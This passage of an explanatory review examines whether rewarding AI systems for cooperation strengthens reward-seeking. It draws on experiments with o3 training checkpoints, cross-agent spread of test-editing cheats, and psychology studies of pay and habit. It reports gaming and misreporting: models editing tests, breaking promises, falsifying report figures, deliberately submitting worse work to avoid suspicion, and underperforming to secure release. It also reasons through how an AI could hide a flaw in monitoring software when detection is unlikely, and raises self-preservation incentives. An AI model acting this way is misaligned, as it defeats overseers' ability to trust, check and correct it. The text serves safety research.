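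On three other sets of tasks, the measure was right about two of the models but showed the user-pleasing one leaning slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this more to the model than to the measure. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader, and the user-pleasing training had worked least well. When asked directly whom it served, the user-pleasing model named users 82% of the time, while the grader-pleasing model named the grader 99% of the time. The training had still moved the gap toward users on all four sets of tasks. The method therefore seems more reliable for detecting a change in a model, which is what matters here, than for establishing whom the model puts first.

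The researchers also looked for signs that the models had realized the documents were invented. In about 80,000 answers, they found one in which a model wondered whether the claims about grading might be a red herring. A model could have doubts without writing them down, though. Højmark and colleagues also expect that invented documents may stop working on more capable models.

### What happened during o3's training

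The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each of the four o3 checkpoints, covering every pairing of the four parties, each style choice and both directions. They tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations. Ten of these set the coding task in a morally loaded scenario, such as filing a compliance report for an airline whose readings all exceed the legal limit, but the researchers counted only the code's style.

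Averaged over the 14 evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. In each case, the estimated probability of an increase rounded to 1.000. Gaps between the other parties stayed flat or changed much less, although the probability that users gained relative to EU law was 0.98. If training had only made the model better at absorbing documents, or more willing to obey whomever they described, those gaps should have grown as well.

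Results varied considerably around the average. On short Python tasks, the probability of a rise was above 0.99 against every opponent. It was between 0.60 and 0.81 on a set of standard programming exercises. On coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma, the model's preference for the grader over users probably fell (the probability of a rise was 0.17). In the ten scenario tasks, the probability exceeded 0.95 in 20 of 30 comparisons. These probabilities account only for the uncertainty from sampling a limited number of answers. Each rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy, and another copy trained on the same claims might behave somewhat differently. When the researchers repeated the training for one setting five times on a smaller model, the results fell within six points of each other, but the five runs shared most of their documents.

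Preferring the grader's favourite quotation marks is harmless in itself, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other set, their preferences are reversed. The test is a programming job that requires a restricted editing tool. To get the access it needs, the model must promise a supervisor never to use that tool, so it can finish the job only by breaking its promise. The table shows how often the model broke it.

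| o3 checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | about 68 |

In a second test, the model can avoid trouble by falsifying figures in a regulatory report. The gap was again small early in training and large late in training.

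The late checkpoint already broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader wanted the task finished changed little. Believing that the grader wanted honesty lowered the rate to 9%, compared with 24% for the early checkpoint under the same belief. This gives a developer reasons both for and against paying with reward. The late checkpoint, which was more reward-seeking, behaved better than the early one when it thought good behaviour would score well, but much worse when it thought the opposite.

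### Whether the grader comes to mind or wins the argument

The rising gap could mean that the disposition to please the grader operates more often, or that it more often overrides other dispositions. Section one called these frequency and priority, and the coding-style results do not separate them well. Later checkpoints mentioned the contents of the documents more often in their written reasoning. Among the longest stretches of reasoning in the ten scenario tasks, the share that did so rose from about 1% to 11%. They almost always mentioned the grader's preference, and hardly ever that of users, leaders or EU law. A model that recalls only the grader's preference about quotation marks will follow it without weighing it against anyone else's.

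The researchers tried to account for this by keeping only answers in which the model correctly recalled at least one party's preference and misremembered none. The average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each opponent. But the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any of the ten scenario tasks, and it included answers in which the model had considered only the grader.

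The promise test is better evidence about priority because the model has just made a promise to a supervisor and doesn't need to recall anything from the documents to see that using the tool would break it. In one transcript that the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It considered admitting that it couldn't do the task, judged that the grader would fail that answer, and then made the promise and broke it.

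Other explanations had less support. The gap grew even among answers with reasoning of similar length, and it grew whether the researchers measured it in log-odds or percentages. The late checkpoint rated the documents slightly less realistic than the early one did, but this was true of documents about every party. It remains possible that training on code made the model associate programming with graders in general. The researchers suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but have not yet done so.

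### A different result when the prompt names the grader's preference

The upward trend disappeared when Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt. Both o3 checkpoints favoured the grader wherever the statement appeared, but when it was in the developer's instructions, the early checkpoint did so more strongly than the late one. When it was in the user's message, the late checkpoint favoured the grader over users by 69 points, compared with 56 for the early one, and both favoured the grader over OpenAI's leadership about equally. Five other prompt-based tests also showed no consistent order between the checkpoints.

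The researchers think the late checkpoint more often treats such a prompt as a puzzle about what the tester wants, which makes its response less clear. It also follows instructions less well in general, which would shrink its gaps whatever its motives. They acknowledge that the results are also consistent with no growth in reward-seeking, but they consider that less likely, partly because the document method shows growth and partly because they expected training to increase reward-seeking. The second reason adds little, since the study was meant to test that expectation. The document method does have the advantage of giving the model nothing to be suspicious of.

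A developer who pays a model with reward would normally have to tell it about the offer, so the prompt results may be more relevant here. They suggest that a model's response to an offer can be fragile. With GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model that had gone through safety training, adding a short label that looked like test data changed gaps of 19 and 40 points in the grader's favour to gaps of 9 and 5 points against it. Mallen's insistence on honest trials therefore seems sensible, though nobody has shown that such trials would remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested.

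### Rewarded cheating and rewarded success

Redwood Research had independently trained two models on coding tasks in a way that taught them to reward-hack, passing the tests by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to both models. The average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions rose from 33 points to 86 in the version based on gpt-oss-120b. It rose only from 2 to 15 in the one based on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, which agrees with Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the training less deeply.

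The invented documents never mention editing test files. Learning only to edit test files would not explain why the model became more responsive to a grader's opinion of for-loops, so the training seems to have strengthened something more general.

The o3 run suggests that reward-seeking can grow even when graders rarely reward cheating, so careful payments for real cooperation might still strengthen it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined that run in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, and reported that successful reward hacking stayed very rare in its training tasks. Reward-seeking apparently grew while the model was earning most of its reward legitimately. In terms of the two-motive example, thinking about the grader may have led to correct answers slightly more often than not thinking about it, for instance by reminding the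 model to handle cases that a hidden test might cover. But OpenAI could count only the hacking it detected, and graders can also reward honest mistakes.

### Models that reason about being graded

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied o3's written reasoning during its capability training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario, such as whether hidden tests will run after the answer is submitted. Metagaming became more common over training, both on alignment tests and on hard engineering problems. One kind of metagaming, reasoning that the task was an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% of answers on alignment tests, even though the training had included no such tasks. It stayed at zero on the engineering problems.

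Longer reasoning does not account for the change, because metagaming also rose on a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed. The model began to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was supposedly judging it, and it searched more often for the grader's files. OpenAI has seen similar increases in more recent training runs.

There are signs of the same thing in models from 2026, several of which Højmark and colleagues collect:

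- Early training snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and shaped their answers to suit it. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor reading the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned.
- Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. Anthropic lists the case among instances of covering up wrongdoing in the model's system card, the report that a developer publishes on a model's testing.
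- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what a task's secret tests contained. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by it than by any public model it had previously tested in the same set-up.

These observations show that o3 is not the only model that behaves this way, but most of them are weaker evidence than the contrastive measurements, because a model can think about its grader and then ignore it, or act on a belief about the grader without writing it down. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in about 30% of transcripts and acted for the grader's benefit in about 40%.

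Anthropic came closer to a causal test with Claude Fable 5. Its researchers found an internal representation of being graded that grew stronger over training. When they suppressed it while the model worked, the model's reward fell, so awareness of the grader had contributed to that reward. According to passages of the system card quoted in the discussion of Højmark and colleagues' results, suppression changed behaviour mostly in superficial ways, such as reducing the presentation habits that graders like, and the representation was less active in ordinary use.

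*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a 2026 essay, gives another reason for caution by distinguishing flexible pursuit of reward from habits that reward has instilled. For example, a coding assistant may keep exaggerating its success to a user who has made clear that this is unwelcome. An assistant trying to please the person judging it should stop, so the exaggeration looks more like a habit left over from training. In the exchange that follows the essay, its writer accepts that models also adapt to what they believe a grader wants, and cites the contrastive study with interest. The distinction matters for payment because an offer of reward can redirect a model that is pursuing reward but will do little to change a habit.

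### After safety training

Models also go through safety training before release, which could remove the metagaming that capability training added. OpenAI compared the late checkpoint with the released o3 and found that the change differed by test. In a test with an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3% of answers. In the test about falsifying figures, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test where high scores would supposedly block the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

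Even the large drop is hard to interpret, because OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for good reasons or had learned to stop writing about oversight. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward-seeking model that loses reward for misbehaving may update its view of what the grader rewards but keep its underlying preference for reward. The paper recommends that developers audit models for reward-seeking during training instead of waiting until the end.

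*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test of the same checkpoints, in which a hint about reward contradicts the instruction, as in the odd-number example. Across many rewordings, the late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. It decoded hints written in a programming language that is very hard to read. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt warned that people would review its reasoning for doing so, after concluding that the warning was a bluff.

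The lower rate in the released model suggests that safety training had some effect. In the comments under the post, a researcher who had studied these checkpoints wrote that the tendency was "definitely not completely undone", and that the biggest open question was how much of it safety training had removed and how much it had hidden. OpenAI, in a remark quoted in the same comments, said that reasoning about reward also increased when it gave safety-trained models further capability training, though it had not looked into this closely. If that is right, the tendency could return in a paid system whose developer keeps training it.

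### Reward as an end and reward as a means

None of these measurements can distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake, and so could be satisfied by payment, from one that wants reward only as a means to something else.

Readers of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* disagreed about which of these o3 resembled. One thought that exploiting a hint so crudely suggested that o3 only wanted reward on the task at hand, because a model with longer-term plans would avoid exposing itself. The researcher replied that this checkpoint had not yet been trained to appear well behaved, so it had no reason to think exposure would harm it. A model with a further aim might also have learned to pursue reward directly, without thinking of that aim each time. The researcher didn't believe that o3 was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal, which seemed beyond its abilities,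 but concluded that nobody could currently tell the two kinds of motive apart in a real model. Asking o3 didn't help, because almost any question touching on reward led it to speculate at length about what the questioner wanted to hear.

### From capability training to payments

The contrastive study follows one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. It has no parallel run with more accurate graders or less varied tasks, so it can't show which feature of the training made reward-seeking grow. No one appears to have published results from repeating the measurement on another company's training run.

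Payments for cooperation would differ from o3's rewards in two ways, which would have opposite effects on reward-seeking. Capability training uses hard tasks that models often fail, so rewards vary a lot and the updates are large. Payments to a system that nearly always cooperates would hardly vary, so they would train it much less. But an offer of payment makes the model think about reward on every task, whereas o3 usually had to think of the grader unprompted.

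A researcher could use the method to test this directly by training several copies of one checkpoint to cooperate under identical rewards, telling only some of them that the reward was payment, and then comparing their grader gaps. Højmark and colleagues have published their documents, so a group without access to a large company's models could try this on an open-weight model. If the experiment found no difference, that result alone would be hard to trust, because the copies might simply not have adopted the beliefs they were trained on. The team had to adjust its documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked. The experiment would also need a model already known to respond, such as Redwood's reward hacker, to show that the measure was working.

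## Can a payment strengthen reward-seeking if the deployed model's weights never change?

Reward-seeking grew in o3 during training that changed its weights. A payment that leaves the deployed model's weights unchanged cannot reinforce anything in that model, so its underlying disposition stays the same however many such payments it receives. Its behaviour can still change, because a payment alters what the model has left to gain. Traces of the payment can also end up in the model's memory or in data that developers later use for training.

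### The three methods compared

Suppose a programming assistant does 1,000 tasks and its developer pays it a reward of 1 for each.

The developer could compute the weight update that the reward would cause and then discard it. The next task goes to the original model, so the updates don't accumulate. Redwood Research estimates that computing an update for every output would add about 70% to the cost of running the AI, which may not matter when the AI spends much of its time waiting for large experiments or for people. This protection depends on discarding the updates. If the developer instead kept updating the same copy after each task, that copy would have been trained on its payments after 1,000 tasks, and deploying it would make the payments ordinary training.

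Telling the model truthfully that its score is already at the maximum costs almost nothing. The statement directly affects the model only while it is in the model's context (the text it can currently read), and only if the model believes it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that a new description of reward could redirect a model that has learned to trust such descriptions, without further training. Mallen thinks developers should earn that trust by being honest, at least in a reserved part of the prompt. He doubts they could later exploit it with lies, because AIs that carry information between jobs would probably find out.

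If the developer applies the updates to the deployed model, each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. Identical payments don't push the weights in any direction on average, as section two explained, but when payments vary, small pushes in the same direction can add up over 1,000 tasks.

All three methods usually involve telling the model about its reward, since a secret payment gives it no reason to cooperate. That reminder could make the model seek reward more often during paid work, even though its weights are unchanged, unless satisfying its wish for reward reduces reward-seeking more than the reminder increases it.

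### What a satisfied wish leaves in charge

A guaranteed reward can weaken a model's desire for reward, as discussed in section one, and its other motives then determine how it does the task. Redwood Research compares this to feeding a dog. A hungry dog works hard for a trainer who controls the food, but it is less helpful when the trainer can't see it or when it has found a spilled bag of food. A fed dog has less reason to look for food elsewhere.

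Mallen hopes that an AI that mostly wants to help would then do better work, but he doubts it will go that smoothly. Some reward hacking is probably a fixed habit, and some may come from false beliefs about what the developers intended. Payment wouldn't remove either kind. The wish for reward might also be what keeps the AI trying after its code has failed the tests ten times, so a satisfied AI might give up sooner.

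His example of an AI that is 90% cheaply satisfied and 10% ambitiously misaligned shows a worse possibility. Suppose the AI is writing monitoring software and could hide a flaw in it that would help the AI gain power later. With invented numbers, say the AI values a full reward at 0.9 and a successful flaw at 0.1, and hiding the flaw makes the software worse, which lowers the score from 1 to 0.7. Without a guaranteed payment, the AI would gain 0.1 from hiding the flaw but lose 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 in reward, so it does the job properly.

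Now the developer guarantees a reward of 1 unless someone catches the AI undermining control. Worse software no longer lowers the AI's reward. If the chance of detection is q, the AI gains 0.1 × (1 − q) on average by hiding the flaw and loses 0.9 × q, so hiding it is worthwhile whenever q is below 10%. The AI's motives are still split 90 to 10, and it would go back to honest work if the guarantee ended. But while the guarantee lasts, it acts on its ambition whenever detection is unlikely.

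The satisfied part still restrains the ambition, because an AI with only the ambition would have no payment to lose and would hide the flaw at any q below 100%. Fear of losing the payment also favours helpful motives over ambitious ones, because developers are more likely to see subversion in a grab for power than in an attempt to help. This gives some protection, but it depends on detection. Redwood Research points out that meeting the basic needs of people fundamentally opposed to a government can make it less stable, because they then have more time and energy to organise. A developer would therefore need evidence that nearly all of an AI's unintended wants take little to satisfy, which is much harder to get than evidence that one of them does.

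### Memory and shared work

An AI with fixed weights can still carry information from one job to the next if it keeps notes. An assistant might record that the promised payment arrived and that the reviewer looked only at the tests. If it reads this note before every job, it may think about reward more often. Deleting the note would undo the change, but until then an observer would see more reward-seeking over the months.

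Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, argues that a text-only incentive does not survive a cleared context unless the agent's memory stores it. Su also tested whether such text has any effect. Language models did 60 office-style tasks, such as scheduling and looking up facts, with or without a message that their bonus and continued employment depended on success. They succeeded on 90% of the tasks without the message and 87% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. However, three of the four kinds of task were too easy to show an improvement, and there was no actual bonus. The result is therefore weak evidence that a credible payment would have no effect on a model that wants reward.

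Su's design gives long-lived agents computing resources and permissions that depend on their record, including how long they have served. Su warns that agents that benefit from continued operation also have more to lose from termination, and that a capable agent could therefore learn to protect itself. Payments that start afresh with each task, as in Mallen's main proposal, give an AI less to lose when a developer shuts it down.

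Agents that share work can also change one another's behaviour without training. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used reinforcement learning to produce small coding models that cheated on tests, then showed those models' programs to other models as examples. One of the small models usually cheated by adding a configuration file that made failed tests count as passes. After seeing ten of its programs, all written for other tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 cheated in fewer than 1%. But GPT-5.5 cheated in about a quarter of cases when its first attempt failed and it could revise its program.

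The cheating could continue after the original model had left. Hu and colleagues set up chains in which each model saw only the programs of the one before it. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains and grew in some, and in the growing ones the comments justifying the cheat became more persuasive. They derive a growth factor for cheating while it is still rare:

R = kθ / u

Here k is the number of example programs, θ is the chance that a model cheats when exactly one example contains a cheat, and u is its chance of passing when none do. With five examples and a θ of 0.1, a model with a u of 40% has an R of 1.25, so the share of cheating programs grows by a quarter at each link. If u is 80%, R is about 0.63 and cheating dies out, because honest solutions replace the cheating examples.

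A way of cheating spread in these experiments, but the study did not test whether the receiving models cared more about reward. A model might copy the configuration file because it looks like an ordinary part of the test setup. A wish for reward could spread in a similar way if agents kept leaving one another plans and notes about what the grader rewards, but that would need its own test. Asking models to review their code, or having a separate checker do it, let fewer cheating programs through, although the checkers also rejected some genuine solutions.

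Redwood Research expects shared memory and communication to favour long-term ambition over reward-seeking. An ambitious AI gains helpers by recruiting others, while an AI that wants reward only for its current task has little reason to recruit them. The ambition might need to arise only once, which could happen by chance, because of an unusually ambitious assignment, or because an AI used to seeking reward finds that nobody is giving any and has to work out what it wants instead. Mallen thinks satisfying the AI might reduce this instability. A regular payment would at least give the AI a clear reward to seek, so in this respect preserving reward-seeking could be safer than leaving the AI with no reward to pursue.

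### When records of paid work become training data

A developer might discard every payment update but keep the transcripts, and later train a model to reproduce the best ones. Selecting transcripts this way is much like giving a reward of 1 to those kept and 0 to the rest. If the assistant wrote "payment is guaranteed, so I should cooperate" in a kept transcript, training on it makes both that reasoning and the useful code more likely. Leaving paid sessions out of the training data would prevent this.

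Public accounts of the payments could have a weaker effect. The contrastive experiments on o3 used invented documents to change what a model believed about its grader. Real articles about AIs that cooperate for reward might similarly lead a later model to expect payment, though it could expect payment without wanting it.

In online training, developers keep updating a model on the work it does in actual use, so rewarding that work can directly affect the model's disposition to seek reward. Redwood Research thinks companies may well want online training, because an AI that only makes its work look good is not very useful. Mallen expects mixed effects. An AI whose actions have to keep earning reward is less free to drift toward other goals, and a reward-seeker has less reason to reflect on what it wants. But training against the misbehaviour that developers notice could teach the AI to misbehave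 in ways they don't notice, while it still wants reward. If the reward depended on the success of the whole deployment, the AI might also start to treat all its work as one long task and collude across it.

Mallen expects satiation to work less well under online training, because developers can no longer rely on how the AI generalises from training to use. Online training also makes it harder to tell the model truthfully that its score is already at its maximum. The statement is false if the developer then trains the model on a different score for that task. If every answer does score 1, the developer can't use the scores to tell which answers were better. The developer would have to pay for some tasks and train on others, or offer a varying bonus and accept that it trains the model.

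### Hedonic adaptation

Developers who had planned to leave a satisfied AI's weights alone may still want to train it if it stops trying hard once it has been paid. Mallen thinks a little extra training could feasibly restore its effort, since the AI already has the necessary skills. But he fears that this training could also cause hedonic adaptation, where cheap payments no longer satisfy the AI.

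Suppose the most the developer can easily offer is worth 1 to the AI, and the guaranteed payment is worth 0.98. Trying to seize the rest could gain the AI 0.02 but might lose it 0.98, so the possible loss is 49 times the possible gain. Now suppose the developer trains the AI to work hard for a small bonus. If that training makes the AI care so much about getting more that the same guarantee is worth only 0.6, the possible loss is only 1.5 times the possible gain, so the guarantee deters the AI much less.

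Redwood Research suggests adjusting the payment during or after training. That could work if the AI has come to want something else that is easy to provide. It would not help if nothing easy to provide is valuable enough to the AI any more, and Mallen thinks there may be a basic trade-off. To try hard at a task, an AI may need to focus on what it can gain, and then it can't also treat that gain as trivial compared with what it could lose.

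Developers could restore the effort by training the paid AI to imitate the answers it gave when it wasn't being paid, but Redwood Research warns that this might teach it to ignore the deal. Mallen thinks reinforcement learning with the deal in place is probably safer, perhaps with an unpaid copy judging the answers. By the reasoning in section two, the result would then depend on whether the extra effort comes from wanting the bonus or from wanting to help. For an AI that is useful mainly because it wants to help, Mallen suggests dropping the bonus and raising the guaranteed payment.

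Mallen predicts hedonic adaptation without experimental evidence. A developer could check for it by repeating the offers from the calibration step before and after the training, to see whether it takes a larger payment afterward for the AI to accept the certain option.

### Stopping the updates to desires

If the lasting danger comes from training, one remedy is to stop changing what an AI wants while letting it keep learning facts. Byrnes examines this idea in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, again for a hypothetical brain-like AI, which has two learning processes. One updates its beliefs but not its desires, as when it learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other adjusts its desires according to reward, as when a person tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. The longer the second process runs, the more closely the AI's desires fit the reward,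 including the errors in the reward.

Byrnes thinks switching off the second process after a set time would be too crude, because the AI may learn a bad desire before a good one. "Don't get caught misleading people" may be no harder to learn than "don't mislead people", and it is more directly connected to how people react. Similarly, freezing a model that already seeks reward prevents payment from strengthening its desire for reward, but also preserves that desire.

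He is more interested in blocking some updates and allowing others. He suggests that human compassion works partly like this, because people learn it from those who are physically present and don't unlearn it when nobody is there. A developer could do something similar by keeping payments out of training while still using rewards from tasks that are judged well.

Stopping updates may leave the AI with desires that depend on accidents of early training. Byrnes is more concerned that desires for things such as helpfulness rest on vague concepts, which may extend to new situations in strange ways with no further reward to correct them. He also says that the distinction between behaviour and desire, which is clear in the AI he imagines, is fuzzy and controversial for models trained on human feedback. Developers of language models can choose what to train on, but they have no setting that prevents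 changes to a model's desires while allowing other learning to continue.

### Paying an AI for what it wants

Payment can also give an AI a reason to have or display the preference that earns the payment. In Mallen's calibration, the developer raises the certain payment until the AI is about as willing to take it as to gamble. An AI that understood this could get a larger payment, without any change to its weights, by continuing to choose the gamble even when it preferred the certain payment.

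A promise to compensate AIs enough that none will regret having helped has a similar flaw. An AI with scruples about harming people would need little compensation, while a ruthless one that had given up a chance of power would need a great deal. Developers would therefore pay more to AIs with worse preferences, and an AI with some influence over its own training could benefit from becoming harder to please. Developers might refuse to pay for preferences that an AI acquired to get more compensation, but they would need a way to identify those preferences.

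Paying AIs to reveal that they are misaligned raises the same problem. An employer who paid workers bonuses for admitting disloyalty would give loyal workers a reason to become disloyal, or to pretend to be. One answer is to pay unconditionally. A developer could give an AI $1,000 to spend as it likes and watch what it buys. The AI gets the money whatever its preferences are, so it gains nothing by faking them, and its purchases may show what it wants. This works less well if the developer uses the purchases to set later payments, because the AI then has a reason to buy things that will influence those payments.

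Developers can also create the opposite pressure. Redwood Research notes that if developers withdraw every AI that reveals dangerous motives in an honest test, they select for AIs that are just as misaligned but don't reveal it. If they instead keep the AIs whose wants are easy to discover and satisfy, they favour open reward-seekers. A company that found such models easy to manage might choose them again each generation. Reward-seeking would then become more common among its models, even if no payment had changed a model's weights.

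## What do studies of paid people and rewarded animals suggest?

Mallen uses two comparisons with hunger to argue for satisfying an AI's wish for reward. People rarely steal food when they can get it honestly, and a fed dog is less interested in a spilled bag of food than a hungry dog is. Both comparisons assume that eating satisfies hunger without making it stronger in the long run. That is roughly true, because evolution set how much people care about eating, and a single meal doesn't change it. But the process that gives an AI its rewards also shaped its wish for them. The comparison therefore suits payments kept out of training better than payments that also train the system.

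The dog comparison, which Redwood Research credits to Lukas Finnveden, depends on two more assumptions. The first is that the dog works because it wants the food, since otherwise a full stomach would make no difference. The second is that the dog also has some other reason to help, since otherwise it would stop helping once it was full. Psychologists have studied whether pay weakens people's other reasons for doing a task, and whether animals stop working for a reward they no longer want.

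### Pay and interest in the task

In 1971 the psychologist Edward Deci gave 24 students block puzzles over three sessions. In the second session only, he paid half of them a dollar for each puzzle they solved. During each session he left the room for eight minutes, and the students could continue with the puzzles, read magazines or do nothing. In the third session, the paid students spent about 50 seconds less of this free time on the puzzles than they had in the first, while the others spent nearly 30 seconds more. The difference fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

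Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett found a clearer effect in 1973, in nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some children a "Good Player" certificate for drawing, surprised others with the same certificate afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. One to two weeks later, with no certificates on offer, the children who had been promised one spent about 9% of their free play time drawing, compared with 18% for the surprised children and 17% for those who had received nothing. The certificate reduced drawing only when the children expected it. An AI system offered payment for its cooperation would also expect the reward.

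Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 such experiments in 1999, and *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?*, a later meta-analysis, reported similar results. The table shows how each kind of reward affected people's willingness to do the task in their free time once the reward had stopped. Effects are in standard deviations, so −0.40 means the rewarded group's average was 0.4 standard deviations below the unrewarded group's.

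| What earned the reward | 1999 meta-analysis | Later meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Working on the task | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Finishing the task | −0.36 | −0.48 |
| Doing the task well | −0.28 | −0.24 |
| Praise or other positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.33 |

In the later analysis, unexpected rewards and rewards that did not depend on doing the task had no significant effect. Mallen's guaranteed payment is a little like the second kind, because the system gets it whether its code is good or bad. If AI systems respond as people do, the guaranteed payment should weaken a system's interest in programming less than a bonus for good code would. But the payment does depend on not undermining the developers, so it might weaken any reasons of its own that the system already had for respecting their control.

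Other psychologists disputed the effect for years. In a 1994 meta-analysis, Judy Cameron and David Pierce concluded that the harm was small and mattered little for schools. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic rewards and intrinsic motivation in education*, called that analysis seriously flawed, partly because it mixed interesting tasks with dull ones, in which people had little interest to lose. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001), in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, then analysed the two separately. They found that rewards made people more willing to do dull tasks in their free time. On interesting tasks, tangible rewards did harm when people expected them and the rewards depended only loosely on performance. Rewards for reaching a set standard did no harm and sometimes helped.

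The two sides therefore agree that promising people a prize just for doing something they enjoy tends to reduce their interest in it. They disagree about rewards for doing it well. Deci's side holds that a reward reduces interest when people feel that it controls them. The critics replied that a reward for good work gives people more control, since they can earn it by their own efforts. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (1999) answered in *The undermining effect is a reality after all* that being able to obtain something is different from feeling that one's actions are one's own.

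More recent work has looked at performance as well as free time. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014), a meta-analysis of 40 years of research, found that interest in the task better predicted the quality of people's work, while incentives better predicted its quantity. Interest also mattered less to performance when incentives were tied directly to it. This fits Mallen's suggestion of dropping the bonus for systems that mostly want to help, at least on work whose quality is hard to check.

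Rewards can also create interest. Bardach and Murayama (2025), in *The role of rewards in motivation*, argue that a student who starts learning for a prize may come to find the learning itself rewarding. They warn that prizes may become a hindrance once this has happened. Applied to AI, this would favour paying a system early and withdrawing the payment as better motives replaced reward-seeking, though nobody knows whether a language model's motives can change this way.

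None of these experiments shows that paying people makes them want money more. They measured interest in the task, and a student can lose interest in puzzles without caring more about money. Still, if payment weakened a system's wish to help, it would more often choose reward when the two conflicted, even if its wish for reward had not grown. The training rule gives no reason to expect payment to have that effect, because rewarding cooperation that comes from helpfulness strengthens helpfulness, as section two explained.

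### Rats and food they no longer want

In 1982 the psychologist Christopher Adams trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Some rats earned 100 pellets and others 500. Adams then gave them pellets away from the lever, followed by an injection that made them sick, so they came to dislike the pellets. He then let them press the lever again but delivered no pellets, so they could not learn from the results of pressing. The rats with less training pressed much less than similar rats that still liked the pellets. The rats with more training kept pressing even though they would no longer eat the pellets.

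Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed, because it depends on wanting the outcome, and the second kind a habit. In theories of habit, repeated reward links a situation directly to an action, so the animal can act without considering the outcome.

This undercuts a simple version of the worry about payment. Adams's longer-trained rats had received five times as many rewards, and the extra rewards made their behaviour depend less on wanting the pellets. If language models worked the same way, a paid system might, after long reinforcement, cooperate whether or not it wanted reward at that moment, and so keep cooperating after a missed payment.

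Long reinforcement could also make cheating a habit. A system that had earned reward on thousands of tasks by editing test files might keep editing them even after its developer guaranteed it the top score. Mallen expects some reward hacking to become entrenched in this way. The developer would then have a system that cheats by habit and still seeks reward in other situations.

Feeding rats until they are full is closer to Mallen's proposal than making them sick. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food pellets, and the experimenters tested some of them when they were no longer hungry. After moderate training, these rats pressed less only if they had already eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry, apparently because they had to discover that the pellets were worth less on a full stomach. After longer training, even this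 experience made no difference to how much they pressed. In a second experiment, the change depended on how many pellets the rats had eaten while hungry, not on the extra lever-pressing.

A fed dog may keep working for food until it learns that food is less enjoyable on a full stomach. An AI system might similarly keep chasing reward after its developer truthfully told it that its score was already at the maximum, especially if reward had been scarce throughout its training. Mallen's honest trials could provide the experience it lacks, but a model with fixed weights would retain that experience only in its context or notes.

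Long training doesn't always produce habits. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a review, describes many experiments in which animals remained sensitive to the value of a reward after extensive training. Experiments by the psychologist Mark Bouton and colleagues suggest that predictability is part of the explanation. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) reports that about 360 rewards were enough to create a habit when rats could press a lever throughout long sessions. When pressing earned rewards only during a 30-second tone, rats remained goal-directed after more than 1,000 rewards.

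In that experiment, only about half the tones brought a pellet. When the researchers made every tone bring at least one, pressing became a habit. Bouton's explanation is that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once the reward is certain. But when the signal was the lever itself sliding into the cage, the rats formed habits whether or not the reward was certain.

Bouton also found that habits were easy to undo. Rats with a well-established habit became goal-directed again after an unexpected meal of a different food, or when moved to a different cage. The rats had kept their earlier, goal-directed learning, and it carried over to new places better than the habit did.

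A guaranteed payment for every cooperative task is about as predictable as a reward can be, so on Bouton's account it is well suited to forming a habit of cooperation. But the habit would be least dependable in unfamiliar situations, where developers most need the system to cooperate. There the system might start considering what it could gain, and any wish for reward that had persisted alongside the habit could guide its behavior again.

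### The search for the same effect in people

The main evidence that long training creates habits in people came from a 2009 experiment with 31 participants by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues. People pressed keys to earn two snacks, for either one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterwards, while those with three days kept pressing.

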